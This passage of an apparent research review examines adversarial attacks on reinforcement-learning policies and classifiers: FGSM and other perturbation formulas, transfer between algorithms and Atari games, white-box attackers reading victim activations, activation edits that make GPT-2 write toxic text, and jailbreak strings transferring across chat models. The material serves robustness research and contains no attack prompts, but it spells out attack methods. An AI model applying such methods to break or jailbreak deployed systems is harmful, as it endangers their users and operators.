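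Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, suggest why a distance might fail like this, using image classifiers. They argue that a distance between features measures how unusual the network's representation is, when the aim is to detect whether the input came from a different source. A classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much as it represented cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537.

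They also found that most directions in the feature space only add noise to the distance. Restricting the distance to the most informative directions raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse, so nobody could have picked them in advance. Choosing directions is slightly easier when studying a policy's failures, because the policy's output weights show which directions in the last layer can affect its actions.

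That is one reason the choice of layer matters. Activations near the input mostly reflect what the victim observes, and those near the output mostly reflect what it is about to do. Gleave and colleagues joined both hidden layers into one vector, so their scores can't show which layer the adversary affected more. Scoring the layers separately would show whether the effect grows or shrinks toward the output.

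The reference record matters at least as much. In the robot games, "normal" means play against one particular opponent, which is probably why other ordinary opponents looked so strange in Sumo Humans. Normal play can also be unsuccessful, since the reference record for You Shall Not Pass includes the many matches the runner lost to the normal blocker.

Researchers who monitor robots for failure usually do the reverse and use only successful runs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine scores this way for robots trained to imitate demonstrations. They reason that failures must lie outside the training distribution because the training data consist of successes. This assumption is convenient for building an alarm, but it presupposes much of what step 2 is supposed to establish. In their own tests, robots could handle some unfamiliar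 conditions. For example, one trained to wipe up spills with white and grey towels could sometimes do it with a green one.

### The case for and against atypicality as the cause

Several results support step 2. The adversary pushed the victim's activations further from normal than any other opponent did. Masking the adversary's position, which should remove much of the disturbance, let the runner win almost every match. The Atari results point the same way. Zhang and colleagues' detector reliably flagged perturbations computed to make the policy choose its least likely action, but mostly did not flag mild random noise. However, their figures cover only detection, not how much worse the policy played.

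The random opponent is evidence against this, because it was nearly as atypical as the adversary but almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or Sumo Humans. Step 2 could still hold if there is a threshold that the adversary crosses and the random opponent just misses. But the threshold would have to fall in the narrow gap between the two in both games, and nobody has offered a reason why it should.

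The Sumo Humans result is harder to explain away. The unfamiliar normal opponents and the random opponent induced equally atypical activations under the mixture model, although normal opponents often win. So among those opponents, the likelihood does not predict who wins. Part of the reason is surely that a skilled wrestler can win by wrestling well rather than by confusing its opponent, but atypical activations need not be a sign of confusion either.

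The atypical activations may also be partly a result of the failure rather than its cause. A runner that has fallen over keeps sending unusual joint readings into its network, perhaps for the rest of the match, and the average likelihood includes those timesteps. Losing should not look atypical in itself, because the reference record contains many matches that the runner lost to a normal blocker, but it might if the runner falls in a new way or spends longer on the ground. Scoring only the timesteps before the runner loses its balance would show whether its activations are already atypical by then, and the team's existing recordings may be enough to do this.

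Studies of robot monitoring have quantitatively tested the looser claim that atypical activations accompany failure. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) used policies trained by imitation on five tasks, such as folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They made some runs unfamiliar, for example by changing the sizes of blocks, and tried to predict which runs would fail. They write that "Not all OOD [out-of-distribution] observations lead to failure".

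Their novelty score works on the policy's internal representation of what it observes. A network g with random, fixed weights turns each representation into a list of numbers, and a second network f learns to imitate g on successful runs only. The score is

s = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖,

which is small for familiar observations, where f has had practice, and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones. Averaged over the five tasks, an alarm based on this score had a balanced accuracy of 67%, where 50% is chance. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone.) The figure ranged from 55% for pushing a T-shaped block to 80% for the chair. Another method, which measured the distance from clusters of normal representations, set off a false alarm in about three quarters of the successful runs.

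Römer and colleagues did better with a score for how uncertain the policy was about its next actions (74%), and best when they required both scores to be high (78%). This fits the output-layer example, since a shift in the activations is more worrying when there is also a sign that it has affected the action. But uncertainty is not the only such sign. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes robots that stall or drift off course while their behaviour stays consistent, much like Lim and Soh's box-carrying robots, which stopped.

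These robots all learned by imitation and faced unfamiliar conditions rather than an attacker, so the percentages do not apply to adversarial policies. The percentages still make it unlikely that atypical activations are sufficient for failure in general. Atypical activations are also not necessary for failure, since an attack can succeed while the victim's activations look normal.

Only a narrower version of step 2 survives, in which the adversary wins because it moves the victim's activations in a particular harmful direction, and the large distance from normal accompanies that movement or is a by-product. This fits the results from the robot games, including those with the random opponent. It explains the failure better but gives less reason to predict that other systems will fail. Distance from normal can be computed for any network, but a harmful direction depends on one network's weights,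 and a separately trained network need not have a matching one.

### Restoring normal activations

An experiment could distinguish between the two versions by changing the activations directly. You Shall Not Pass suits this experiment because the runner has no recurrent memory, which would complicate it. The experimenter runs two copies of the runner's network during a match against the adversary. Copy A controls the runner and receives the true observations. Copy B receives the same observations of the runner's own body, but a normal blocker's position replaces the adversary's. At every timestep, the experimenter overwrites some of A's activations with B's and checks whether the runner stays on its feet.

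Overwriting the whole last layer would be pointless because copy A would then do exactly what copy B does. The experiment would be a more elaborate form of masking, which cannot show whether the distance from normal or a specific misleading signal caused the harm, because it removes both.

The informative experiments restore only part of the activations. In the last layer, some of the difference between A and B lies in directions that affect the output, and the rest lies in directions that do not. Removing the part that does not affect the output would make the activations look more normal without changing any action. If most of the adversary's distance lay in that part, most of the atypicality in the layer would be a by-product rather than a cause of the failure. The experimenter could check this using the recorded activations and the output weights, without playing a match.

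The first layer has no such shortcut. The experimenter would have to restore the directions that contribute most to the distance in one set of matches and the directions that most influence the action in another, then compare how often the runner recovers. Each mixture of A and B also needs its own likelihood score, because a vector assembled from two copies may be one that neither copy would produce, and could be more atypical than the vector it replaced.

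The opposite experiment is simpler. It would pit the runner against a normal blocker and push the runner's activations as far from normal as the adversary does, but in random directions. If distance alone causes the failure, the runner should fall. If the runner falls only when the push follows the adversary's direction, the narrower version is right. Matches against the random opponent are already an informal version of this test, and the runner usually crosses the line in them.

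### Attackers that read the victim's activations

The adversaries described so far see only the game. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* trained white-box adversarial policies, which choose an action at each timestep using both the game state and a vector m_t of numbers from inside the victim's network.

The main experiments used simulated football with 20 victims, each trained for 50 million timesteps. One attacker received no internal information about the victim. Another received the victim's action probabilities and its value estimate, which is its forecast of its future reward. A third received the activations of the victim's last layer, and a fourth received all of these. The three attackers with internal information learned faster than the one without it and performed better by the end of training, and the differences were statistically clear. The two that received activations did as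 well after 5 million timesteps as the attacker without internal information did after 50 million.

The activations are evidently useful to an attacker. The victim computes them from the state of the game, which the attacker can already see, so they add no facts about the match. But they give the attacker the results of the victim's own processing, which an ordinary attacker has to work out by trial and error. This helps the attacker anticipate the victim, and it would help just as much if the activations stayed within their normal range. The attackers were rewarded for goals and progress down the field, not for producing unusual activations, so their success alone is not evidence for step 2.

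The paper's other experiment comes closer to a causal test. The attacker directly altered the activations of GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters, to make it write toxic text. The prompt stayed the same, so any change in the output must have come from the altered activations. This shows that altering activations can be enough to produce a failure, at least in that model. However, the attacker had searched for harmful alterations, so its success could equally be due to the direction in which it moved the activations or to how far it moved them.

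In an earlier version of the paper, titled *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman tested whether training against such attackers makes a policy more robust. They trained two simulated robots while attackers disturbed their movements, then tested the robots with altered mass and friction. Average rewards were 1,019 for one robot and 716 for the other after training against white-box attackers, compared with 914 and 645 after training against ordinary attackers. Casper and colleagues call the improvements modest, and only the second robot's was statistically clear.

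White-box access would also allow a direct test of whether an adversary needs atypical activations. The experimenter could train adversaries with the reward

R_β = R − β · M(h),

where R is the usual reward for beating the victim, M(h) is the Mahalanobis distance of the victim's activations from normal play, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at zero this is the original attack. If adversaries went on winning as β rose and the victim's activations returned to their normal range, atypicality would be unnecessary even in the games where Gleave and colleagues found it. A falling win rate would be harder to interpret, because the penalty also discourages lying on the ground or kneeling, and an adversary might need those postures for reasons that have nothing to do with how improbable the resulting activations are.

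## Transfer of input perturbations between policies, algorithms and games

Input perturbations allow a cleaner test of transfer than adversarial policies do. An experimenter can add the same change to the observations of two different policies and compare the damage with that caused by random noise of the same size. The perturbation doesn't directly change the state of the game, so it can't make the victim fail by tripping or blocking it.

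### The fast gradient sign method

The usual starting point is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first developed for image classifiers. Let x be an observation, such as the pixel values of a video-game frame, θ the weights of the policy's network, and y the network's output, which assigns a weight to each action. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how far the output is from putting all its weight on the action it currently favours. The perturbation is

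η = ε sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇_x J gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The method keeps only the sign, so it brightens a pixel by ε if that raises the loss and darkens it by ε if not. The attacker doesn't know the right action, so the method assumes that the policy's top-ranked action is a good one, which is reasonable for a well-trained policy.

A linear example shows how tiny input changes can add up to a large change in output. Suppose the output is w · x, where x holds four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and every weight in w has size m. With ε = 0.001, FGSM changes the output by 0.001 × 28,224 × m = 28.2m, because every pixel change moves the output in the same direction. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the effects cancel and the typical change in output is 0.001 × √28,224 × m, or 0.168m.

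To attack a policy whose weights are hidden, the attacker trains another policy with weights θ′ and computes the gradient on that one:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇_x J(θ′, x, y′)),

where y′ is the source's output for the frame x. The target then acts on x̃. The source never plays in this match, but it computes a fresh perturbation for every frame that the target sees.

The linear example also shows that a perturbation can transfer between policies that have little in common. Suppose the target's weights have the same size m as the source's, but their signs agree on only 51% of the pixels. The transferred perturbation then pushes the output in the intended direction on 51% of the pixels and in the opposite direction on 49%, for a net change of 2% of 28.2m, or 0.56m. That is still more than three times the typical effect of random noise. Real networks are not linear, but the example is a reason to measure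 how much damage a transferred perturbation does, as well as whether it does more than noise.

### Transfer within one Atari game

Huang, Papernot and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). Unlike DQN, TRPO and A3C adjust the action probabilities directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting points and kept up to three that came within 80% of the best score. All the policies had the same network architecture and kind of input.

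A DQN policy always picks the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in a pixel usually doesn't affect its choice, and the gradient is zero. To compute perturbations, the team therefore converted the estimated values into probabilities, but left the policy itself unchanged.

When the attacker had full access to the victim's weights, a perturbation of ε = 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so this perturbation is smaller than the gap of about 0.004 between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image. Saving the perturbed frame as an 8-bit image would erase the attack, so the attacker would have to alter the frame after the camera or game had produced it.

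Perturbations lowered scores most when they were computed on the attacked policy itself, less when they came from another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least when they came from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even these last perturbations significantly lowered scores in most games, particularly at larger values of ε. Huang and colleagues report the transfer results only as curves, with each point an average over ten games, so the ordering is more reliable than the size of the differences. Some combinations of algorithm and game, such as A3C on Seaquest, produced only one policy that met the score requirement, so transfer between policies trained with the same algorithm could not be tested there.

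One variant of the attack changed only the few pixels with the most influence, instead of changing every pixel slightly, while keeping the total amount of change the same. In Pong, this produced a fake ball below the real one. For most combinations of game and algorithm, these perturbations did nearly as much harm when transferred across algorithms as they did with full access to the target policy. A fake ball would probably mislead any policy that has learned to follow the ball. If so, policies trained with different algorithms share a weakness that comes from the task, even if their networks process images differently.

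In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70% of their perturbations also affected a second DQN. They trained both networks on the same stored experience, with similar architectures, so the two had more in common than separately trained policies do. The figure is the share of perturbations that affected the second network, not a measure of points lost in the game.

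Transfer seems to increase as the source becomes more like the target. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a later experiment in which Behzadan and others trained a copy of a pole-balancing policy from demonstrations of its play. FGSM perturbations built on the copy also worked on the original, and did so more often when the copy had learned from more demonstrations. This is useful to an attacker who can watch the target, but the shared weaknesses are unsurprising because the copy was trained to imitate the target.

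### Transfer across algorithms and training conditions

Wu and colleagues also summarise stronger results across algorithms. Perturbations designed for DQN remained substantially effective against A2C (a close relative of A3C) and PPO. Attacks designed for A2C also markedly reduced the scores of other algorithms, but the attacker had to perturb more frames.

These results come from a 2022 conference paper by Fan and Hao, *Precise Key Frames Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The survey describes the experiments as taking place in "strategy game environments", but its table lists the Atari games Pong and Breakout. It gives no scores. The results, as the survey summarises them, agree with the earlier finding that attacks can transfer between algorithms, but they don't help to estimate how much an attack weakens when it transfers.

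According to Peng and colleagues, earlier work on transfer between policy networks showed that an attack on a policy with a recurrent memory can be "quickly adapted" to one without. This suggests at most that the policies share a weakness, and doesn't establish zero-shot transfer.

The source doesn't have to be a policy trained for reward. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) built perturbations from proxy models with other training objectives, including one that imitated the target, and used them against DQN and PPO agents. It concludes that perturbations can transfer between models with very different objectives if the tasks are related closely enough for the models' input gradients to have a similar shape. This is a looser version of the condition in the linear example, where enough of the signs had to agree.

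Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that transfer from a substitute policy is "not always guaranteed" and give this as a reason to generate perturbations another way.

Robot policies trained by imitation also give mixed results. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested universal perturbations, in which the same fixed pattern is added to every frame, against several imitation algorithms. It developed each perturbation on one algorithm and applied it to others trained for the same task, with uniform random noise as the baseline. All the policies used a ResNet-18 image encoder, but each algorithm trained it differently. In Lift, a simple task where most algorithms succeeded more than 90% of the time, transferred perturbations reduced success only slightly. DP and VQ-BET generally held up better than the other algorithms,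 even in the harder tasks, Can and Square. The paper still calls transfer "a critical concern" for deployment, since an attacker with little knowledge of the algorithm could build an effective attack. The mixed results can be consistent with this concern, because an attacker needs only some targets to be vulnerable, whereas predicting that an arbitrary target is vulnerable requires most of them to be.

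*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) considers an attacker with no knowledge of the target's training environment, method or parameters. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020) used two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, to test which of these gaps in knowledge matter most.

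They trained a separate network to produce the perturbations:

s̃ = s + ε tanh(f_θ(s)),

where f_θ is the attacking network and the tanh function keeps every change between −ε and ε. They trained this network to minimise the total reward of several substitute victims at once, and then tested it on a victim trained under conditions that it had not met. Across the whole study, the victims varied in physics (21 versions), reward function (five), action space (five), algorithm (four) and network structure (four).

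Attacks trained on varied victims consistently did better than attacks trained on a single victim when the target had unfamiliar physics, network structure or action space. They sometimes did more damage than attacks with full access to the target. They were generally weaker when the target had learned from a different reward function, although they had some success on Walker2d. Pan and colleagues suggest that a different reward amounts to a different task, and so changes the policy more than the other variations.

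This is some of the best evidence in the area that several policies share a weakness, since a single attacking network had to work on all of them. But the training procedure selects for attacks that transfer, whereas training on a single victim does not. The argument from atypical activations starts from a single system, so the relevant comparison is with the weaker attacks trained on one victim.

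### Transfer between world-model agents

More recent work covers agents that learn a world model. Such an agent compresses each camera frame into an internal state, learns to predict how that state will change, and uses those predictions to improve its actions. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares four agents from one family: Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. They have the same overall structure, size and training budget, and differ mainly in the additional objective that shapes their internal representations.

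The transfer test used one task, Reacher Easy, in which a simulated arm has to reach a target. The team computed perturbations on one agent with a multi-step version of FGSM, then gave the same perturbed frames to the other three. They repeated this at perturbation sizes of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. If R(ε) is the target's score at size ε, the measure of damage is

nAUC = Σ_k ½ [R(ε_k) + R(ε_{k+1})] (ε_{k+1} − ε_k) / (0.16 × 1000)

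Transfer Drop = 1 − nAUC.

The sum is the area under the curve of score against perturbation size, and 1000 is the top of the scoring range. For example, if an agent scored 950, 700, 400, 200, 100 and 50 at the six sizes, the area would be 48.5. Dividing by 160 gives an nAUC of 0.30, so the Transfer Drop would be 0.70.

Perturbations from Dreamer-InfoNCE had an average Transfer Drop of about 0.76 to 0.77 on the three other agents, and those from Dreamer about 0.55 to 0.56. The choice of target made almost no difference for either source. This suggests that Dreamer-InfoNCE produces perturbations that disrupt any agent in the family. If transfer depended on a particular resemblance between two agents, some pairs would probably stand out.

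Transfer Drop divides by 1000 instead of the target's score without an attack, so an agent that scored 900 at every perturbation size would have a Transfer Drop of 0.10 even though the attack had no effect. Zhang and colleagues also don't report a random-noise figure alongside the transfer results. In their main experiments, noise gave values of 0.18 to 0.40 on the same scale, averaged over ten control tasks. Those tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the transferred perturbations lowered scores more than noise would have.

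The study also comes closer than the others to attacking activations. One of its five attack objectives, latent drift, chooses the perturbation that moves the agent's internal state as far as possible from where the clean frame would have put it:

L = ‖z − z_clean‖² + ‖h − h_clean‖²,

where z and h are the two parts of that state. If distance alone did the damage, this ought to be among the strongest attacks. With full access to the victim, it was the strongest for only four of the 80 combinations of agent and task. An attack that lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward was strongest for 32, and one that made its choice of action more random for 28. Those two attacks also transferred best on Reacher Easy.

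A state can be far from its clean value and still be typical, because it may resemble one that the agent often visits at other times. Still, the result fits the narrower account of the robot games, that the direction of a change in activations matters more than its size.

### Carrying a perturbation from one game to another

Each of these tests stayed within one task, except those that changed the reward function. Korkmaz took a perturbation computed in one Atari game and added it to the screen of another.

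The work relies on the idea of a high-sensitivity direction. A vector v is a high-sensitivity direction for a policy π if there is some ε > 0 for which

E[R | π acts on s_t + εv] ≪ E[R | π acts on s_t],

while for a random direction r of the same length

E[R | π acts on s_t + εr] ≈ E[R | π acts on s_t].

Here R is the total discounted reward, and the policy receives the shifted observation at every step. The definition uses reward because a change of action is not always harmful.

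Korkmaz proves that such directions exist in a simple linear policy, which scores each action a as w_a · s and takes the highest-scoring one. Suppose action b is a bad choice in many important states but scores within d of the best action there. Adding εw_b to the observation s raises b's score by ε‖w_b‖². Any other action's score rises by less than αε‖w_b‖², where α is below 1 as long as the weight vectors are not too similar. Once ε(1 − α)‖w_b‖² exceeds d, the policy chooses b in all of those states. A random vector of the same length has little effect, because in many dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to all the weight vectors.

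The procedure for real networks has four steps.

1. Train a policy on the source game, play an episode, and pick one state at random.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes the policy change its action in that state, and keep only its direction, v.
3. Choose a length κ at which random noise has no significant effect on the score.
4. Play an episode of the target game with a policy trained on that game, adding the same perturbation to every observation:

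s*_i = s′_i + κ v / ‖v‖

FGSM uses the source policy to compute a new perturbation for each frame, whereas the perturbation here never changes and does not depend on the target policy or game.

Korkmaz used two methods for the second step. The Carlini-Wagner method looks for the smallest change that leads to a worse action, by minimising

c · J(s_adv) + ‖s_adv − s‖₂²,

where J is the attack's loss and c sets its importance relative to the size of the change. The elastic-net method adds a further penalty, λ₁‖s_adv − s‖₁, which favours changing fewer pixels.

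The damage is expressed as

Impact = (Score_max − Score_set) / (Score_max − Score_min),

where Score_max is the policy's normal score, Score_set its score with the perturbation, and Score_min its score if it takes the worst available action in every state. An impact of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the policy did as badly as it could. In Pong, for example, where scores run from −21 to 21, a policy that normally wins 21–0 and falls to a score of 0 would have an impact of 0.5.

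The table gives impacts for perturbations taken from a random state of the same game and from a different game.

| Target game | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, other game | Carlini-Wagner, same game | Carlini-Wagner, other game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.649 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
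| CrazyClimber | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.228 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 1.000 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.045 |

With the elastic-net method, perturbations from another game had an impact of 0.312 to 0.993, compared with 0.027 to 0.078 for noise, even though each perturbation was a fixed pattern unrelated to what was on the screen. With the Carlini-Wagner method, perturbations from another game had no more impact than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

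The three failures differ. In BankHeist, a Carlini-Wagner perturbation did little damage even when it came from the same game, so there was little to transfer. In CrazyClimber, it had an impact of 0.956 when it came from the same game but 0.036 when it came from another, so it clearly failed to transfer. The elastic-net perturbation had almost the maximum impact on CrazyClimber from either source. Whether policies for different games appear to share a weakness therefore depends heavily on the method used to compute the perturbation.

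Korkmaz also found that 71% of the actions changed by the perturbations in CrazyClimber became the same action, and the climber got stuck in a position that almost any other action would have freed it from. The share was 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. In JamesBond, a perturbation computed separately for each frame with the elastic-net method had an impact of 0.098, compared with 0.612 for a single fixed perturbation. The per-frame perturbations caused a variety of wrong actions, while the fixed one repeatedly pushed the player towards an action that prevented it from jumping far enough over obstacles.

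Korkmaz interprets these shifts as a sign that the directions correspond to non-robust features, and the cross-game results as evidence that different games contain related ones. However, a perturbation could also greatly lower scores in two games for unrelated reasons. For example, it might make one policy keep moving left and another stand still. Scores and action counts cannot distinguish these cases, because they don't show whether the perturbation interferes with the same visual feature in both games.

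### Transfer to policies trained to resist perturbations

Korkmaz then took perturbations from ordinary policies trained with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and tested them on policies trained with SA-DDQN. SA-DDQN includes perturbed observations in its training to make the policy more robust.

| Target game | Same game | Other game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.397 | 0.546 | 0.023 |
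| Pong | 1.000 | 0.659 | 0.019 |
| BankHeist | 0.758 | 0.241 | 0.061 |

For RoadRunner and Pong, the cross-game perturbation came from CrazyClimber. The robust policies lost much of their score to perturbations from a different game and a different training method. This is a serious weakness in the defence, and it makes it less likely that the cross-game effect is an accident of one training algorithm.

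Korkmaz's experiment shows that some directions harm both robust and ordinary policies, but each policy may have many other harmful directions that the other lacks. Korkmaz's conclusion that the policies "share the exact same high-sensitivity directions" is therefore stronger than the experiment supports.

Another test took every perturbation from one DDQN design and varied only the design of the target. Perturbations from another game had impacts of 0.966 to 0.995 on four variants, compared with at most 0.075 for noise. But the test used only Pong, where nearly every computed perturbation in the study had an impact close to 1. A policy that freezes its paddle will lose almost every point, so Pong is poorly suited to detecting differences between targets. The variants are also similar, and some differ only in how they select past experience for training.

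### How far the cross-game result can be trusted

Each figure is an average over ten episodes, which is enough to detect the largest effects but not the smallest. In TimePilot, elastic-net perturbations from another game had an impact of 0.312 (standard error 0.118), compared with 0.031 (standard error 0.063) for noise, a difference of about two standard errors. These errors measure variation between episodes, and there is no estimate of how much the results would change if the policies were retrained from new random starting points. Among the sumo robots and the box-carrying robots, such retraining alone made a large difference to how well an attack worked.

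The main table also doesn't identify the source game for each cross-game figure. A separate heat map compares the pairs of games and shows that directions transfer much better between some pairs than others. RoadRunner stands out because its directions do damage in other games and directions from other games do damage in RoadRunner.

A more basic problem is the choice of noise as the control. Gaussian noise spreads small changes over the whole screen, whereas an elastic-net perturbation of the same overall length makes larger changes to fewer pixels. The perturbations that transferred best in Huang and colleagues' experiments were also concentrated on a few pixels. Perhaps policies are sensitive to any strong, localised mark that stays on the screen. A better control would randomly shuffle the pixels of the elastic-net perturbation, which preserves its length and the number of pixels it changes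 but destroys any pattern that came from the source policy. If the shuffled version did as much damage, that pattern would not be contributing to the effect.

All the games also come from the Arcade Learning Environment and supply images in the same format. A perturbation from one game can be added to images from another only because they have the same dimensions. A perturbation made for a screen image can't be added to the input of a robot that observes 12 numbers. The result therefore applies to different tasks that share an input format, and does not show whether perturbations transfer between systems with different kinds of observation.

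There seems to be no independent replication or published criticism of the cross-game experiment. The most closely related finding is a reason for caution, because Pan and colleagues had the most difficulty when the reward function changed.

Korkmaz did not measure activations, so the results cannot show whether perturbations that transfer also produce atypical activations. A perturbation from another game might push the target's activations far outside their normal range, or it might change the action while leaving the activations within that range. To test this, an experimenter could fit a model to the target's activations in normal play, then use it to score activations recorded under the transferred perturbation, its shuffled version and random noise. The experiment needs no new attack, and the Atari policies are small enough that recording every unit in their last hidden layer would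 take little compute.

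## Evidence from image and language models

Research on image classifiers has measured what a transferred perturbation does inside the target network, which the Atari studies did not. Because classifiers learn from labelled pictures instead of reward, these experiments can show that an attack on internal features transfers between learned systems, but not that it transfers between policies. Chat models and the software agents built on them are closer to policies, because developers usually train them partly by reinforcement learning, but the evidence on them is mostly about how often attacks transfer and includes very little about activations.

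### From altered photographs to jailbreaks

In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to a photograph could make a trained classifier mislabel it. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recounts their further finding that the same altered photograph could usually fool many other networks, even those with a different architecture or separate training images. Transfer has since become a standard way to attack a classifier whose weights are hidden. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, sorts transfer attacks into six classes and warns that some earlier studies may not have compared them fairly, so claims that one method transfers much better than another need some caution.

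Zou and colleagues reported a similar effect with text in 2023. They used openly available language models to find strings of text that work as jailbreaks, getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. According to Gupta and colleagues, strings optimised on the open model Vicuna raised a score for harmful answers by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2, none of which the attackers could inspect. However, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe transfer between language models as inconsistent and hard to predict, especially when the target has had heavy safety training.

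### Shifting a classifier's internal features

Most attacks on classifiers target the output, but a few target a middle layer. The latter are the closest experiments to the argument from atypical activations. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) altered a picture until its features (the activations of a chosen layer) resembled those of a picture from another class. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) used a model of the whole class as the target instead of a single picture.

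They used three convolutional networks, DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, all trained to sort the ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. At a chosen layer l of the source, they trained a small extra network to estimate, from the features f_l(x), the probability that picture x belonged to class c. They then looked for a small change δ to the picture that maximised

p(y = c | f_l(x + δ)),

with no pixel changing by more than 16/255 of the full brightness range, and gave the altered picture to a different network. Another version of the attack also rewarded distance from the original features:

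p(y = c | f_l(x + δ)) + η ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖.

The table shows the share of pictures that the target put in the wrong class the attacker had chosen. The output-based attack won a 2017 competition. Layer numbers run from 0, near the input, to 13, at the output.

| Source and layer | Target | Output-based attack | Feature attack | Feature attack with distance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
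| DenseNet-121, layer 7 | VGG-19 | 1.4% | 15.5% | 29.0% |
| DenseNet-121, layer 7 | ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 18.1% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-50, layer 8 | DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 12.6% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, layer 8 | VGG-19 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 15.9% |

The share of pictures that the target got wrong in any way rose from 44–49% with the output-based attack to 79–83% with the distance term. Targeted success depended heavily on the source model. In an earlier test with ten classes, the best attacks from DenseNet-121 averaged 34% targeted success, while those from VGG-19 averaged 2.3%.

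The distance term raised targeted success by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3, although its weight η was one millionth. It may have had this much effect because the gradient of the probability almost vanishes once the extra network is nearly certain of the class. The attack rescales the gradient at every step and uses only the signs of the result, so even a tiny term can then determine whether each pixel value rises or falls.

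Inkawhich and colleagues also fitted extra networks to the targets so they could measure an attack's effect at each layer of a network it was not built on. Attacks built on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 raised the probability of the chosen class by up to about 80 percentage points in some layers of the target, compared with about 40 for attacks built on VGG-19. The attacks that transferred best had a large effect throughout the networks. Output-based attacks had their largest effect in the last layers of the source network, but this effect did not necessarily reappear in the last layers of the target.

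So a shift in one network's features can cause a related shift in another's, but the shifted features need not be atypical. In a perfect attack, an image of a goose would produce layer 7 activations that look normal for a fire engine. The extra networks can't show whether an attack achieved this, because they estimate the probability of a class, not how common the features are. They can assign a class a probability near 1 based on activations that no real photograph would produce.

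The paper's appendix contains a closer test, with attacks that only need to cause some error. One attack minimised the probability of the picture's true class at the chosen layer. Another ignored classes and moved the features as far as possible from their original values. A third combined the two. With pixel changes of at most 8/255, the combined attack made VGG-19 misclassify 79% of pictures, 27 points more than the best output-based attack. With half that limit, it made VGG-19 misclassify 37%, 9 points more than the best output-based attack. When DenseNet-121 was the source, the attack that used distance alone did slightly better than the combined one. The attack that only minimised the probability of the true class often did worse than the output-based attack.

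This is the best support for the argument from any classifier experiment, because an attack designed only to displace one network's features caused errors in a network with a different architecture. In the world-model agents, by contrast, the attack that maximised latent drift was rarely the strongest. The two results are compatible, because the classifier attack depended heavily on the choice of layer and the latent-drift comparison covered attacks with full access to the victim. Distance was also not the only factor in the classifier results. Because pixel changes are capped, the attack has to find the changes that the source network amplifies most, and other networks may amplify them too. The paper does not include an equally large shift of the features in a random direction, which would have been an informative control.

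This evidence is also limited because these researchers designed the attacks to transfer, and chose the layers by how well attacks transferred to the same targets. (The best layer of a given source was much the same for every target, so they would probably have made the same choice with another target.) As with Pan and colleagues' robots, the weaker attack that was not designed to transfer, here the output-based one, is a fairer guide for the argument.

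Later versions suggest that the effect does not depend on shared training images. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) attacked several layers at once and reports about ten times the targeted success rate of output-based attacks. It found similar margins when the source and target networks had learned different sets of classes, even with no overlap in training data. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) started with an existing adversarial image that fooled only its source network, and adjusted it using a middle layer's activations until it fooled more of the other networks.

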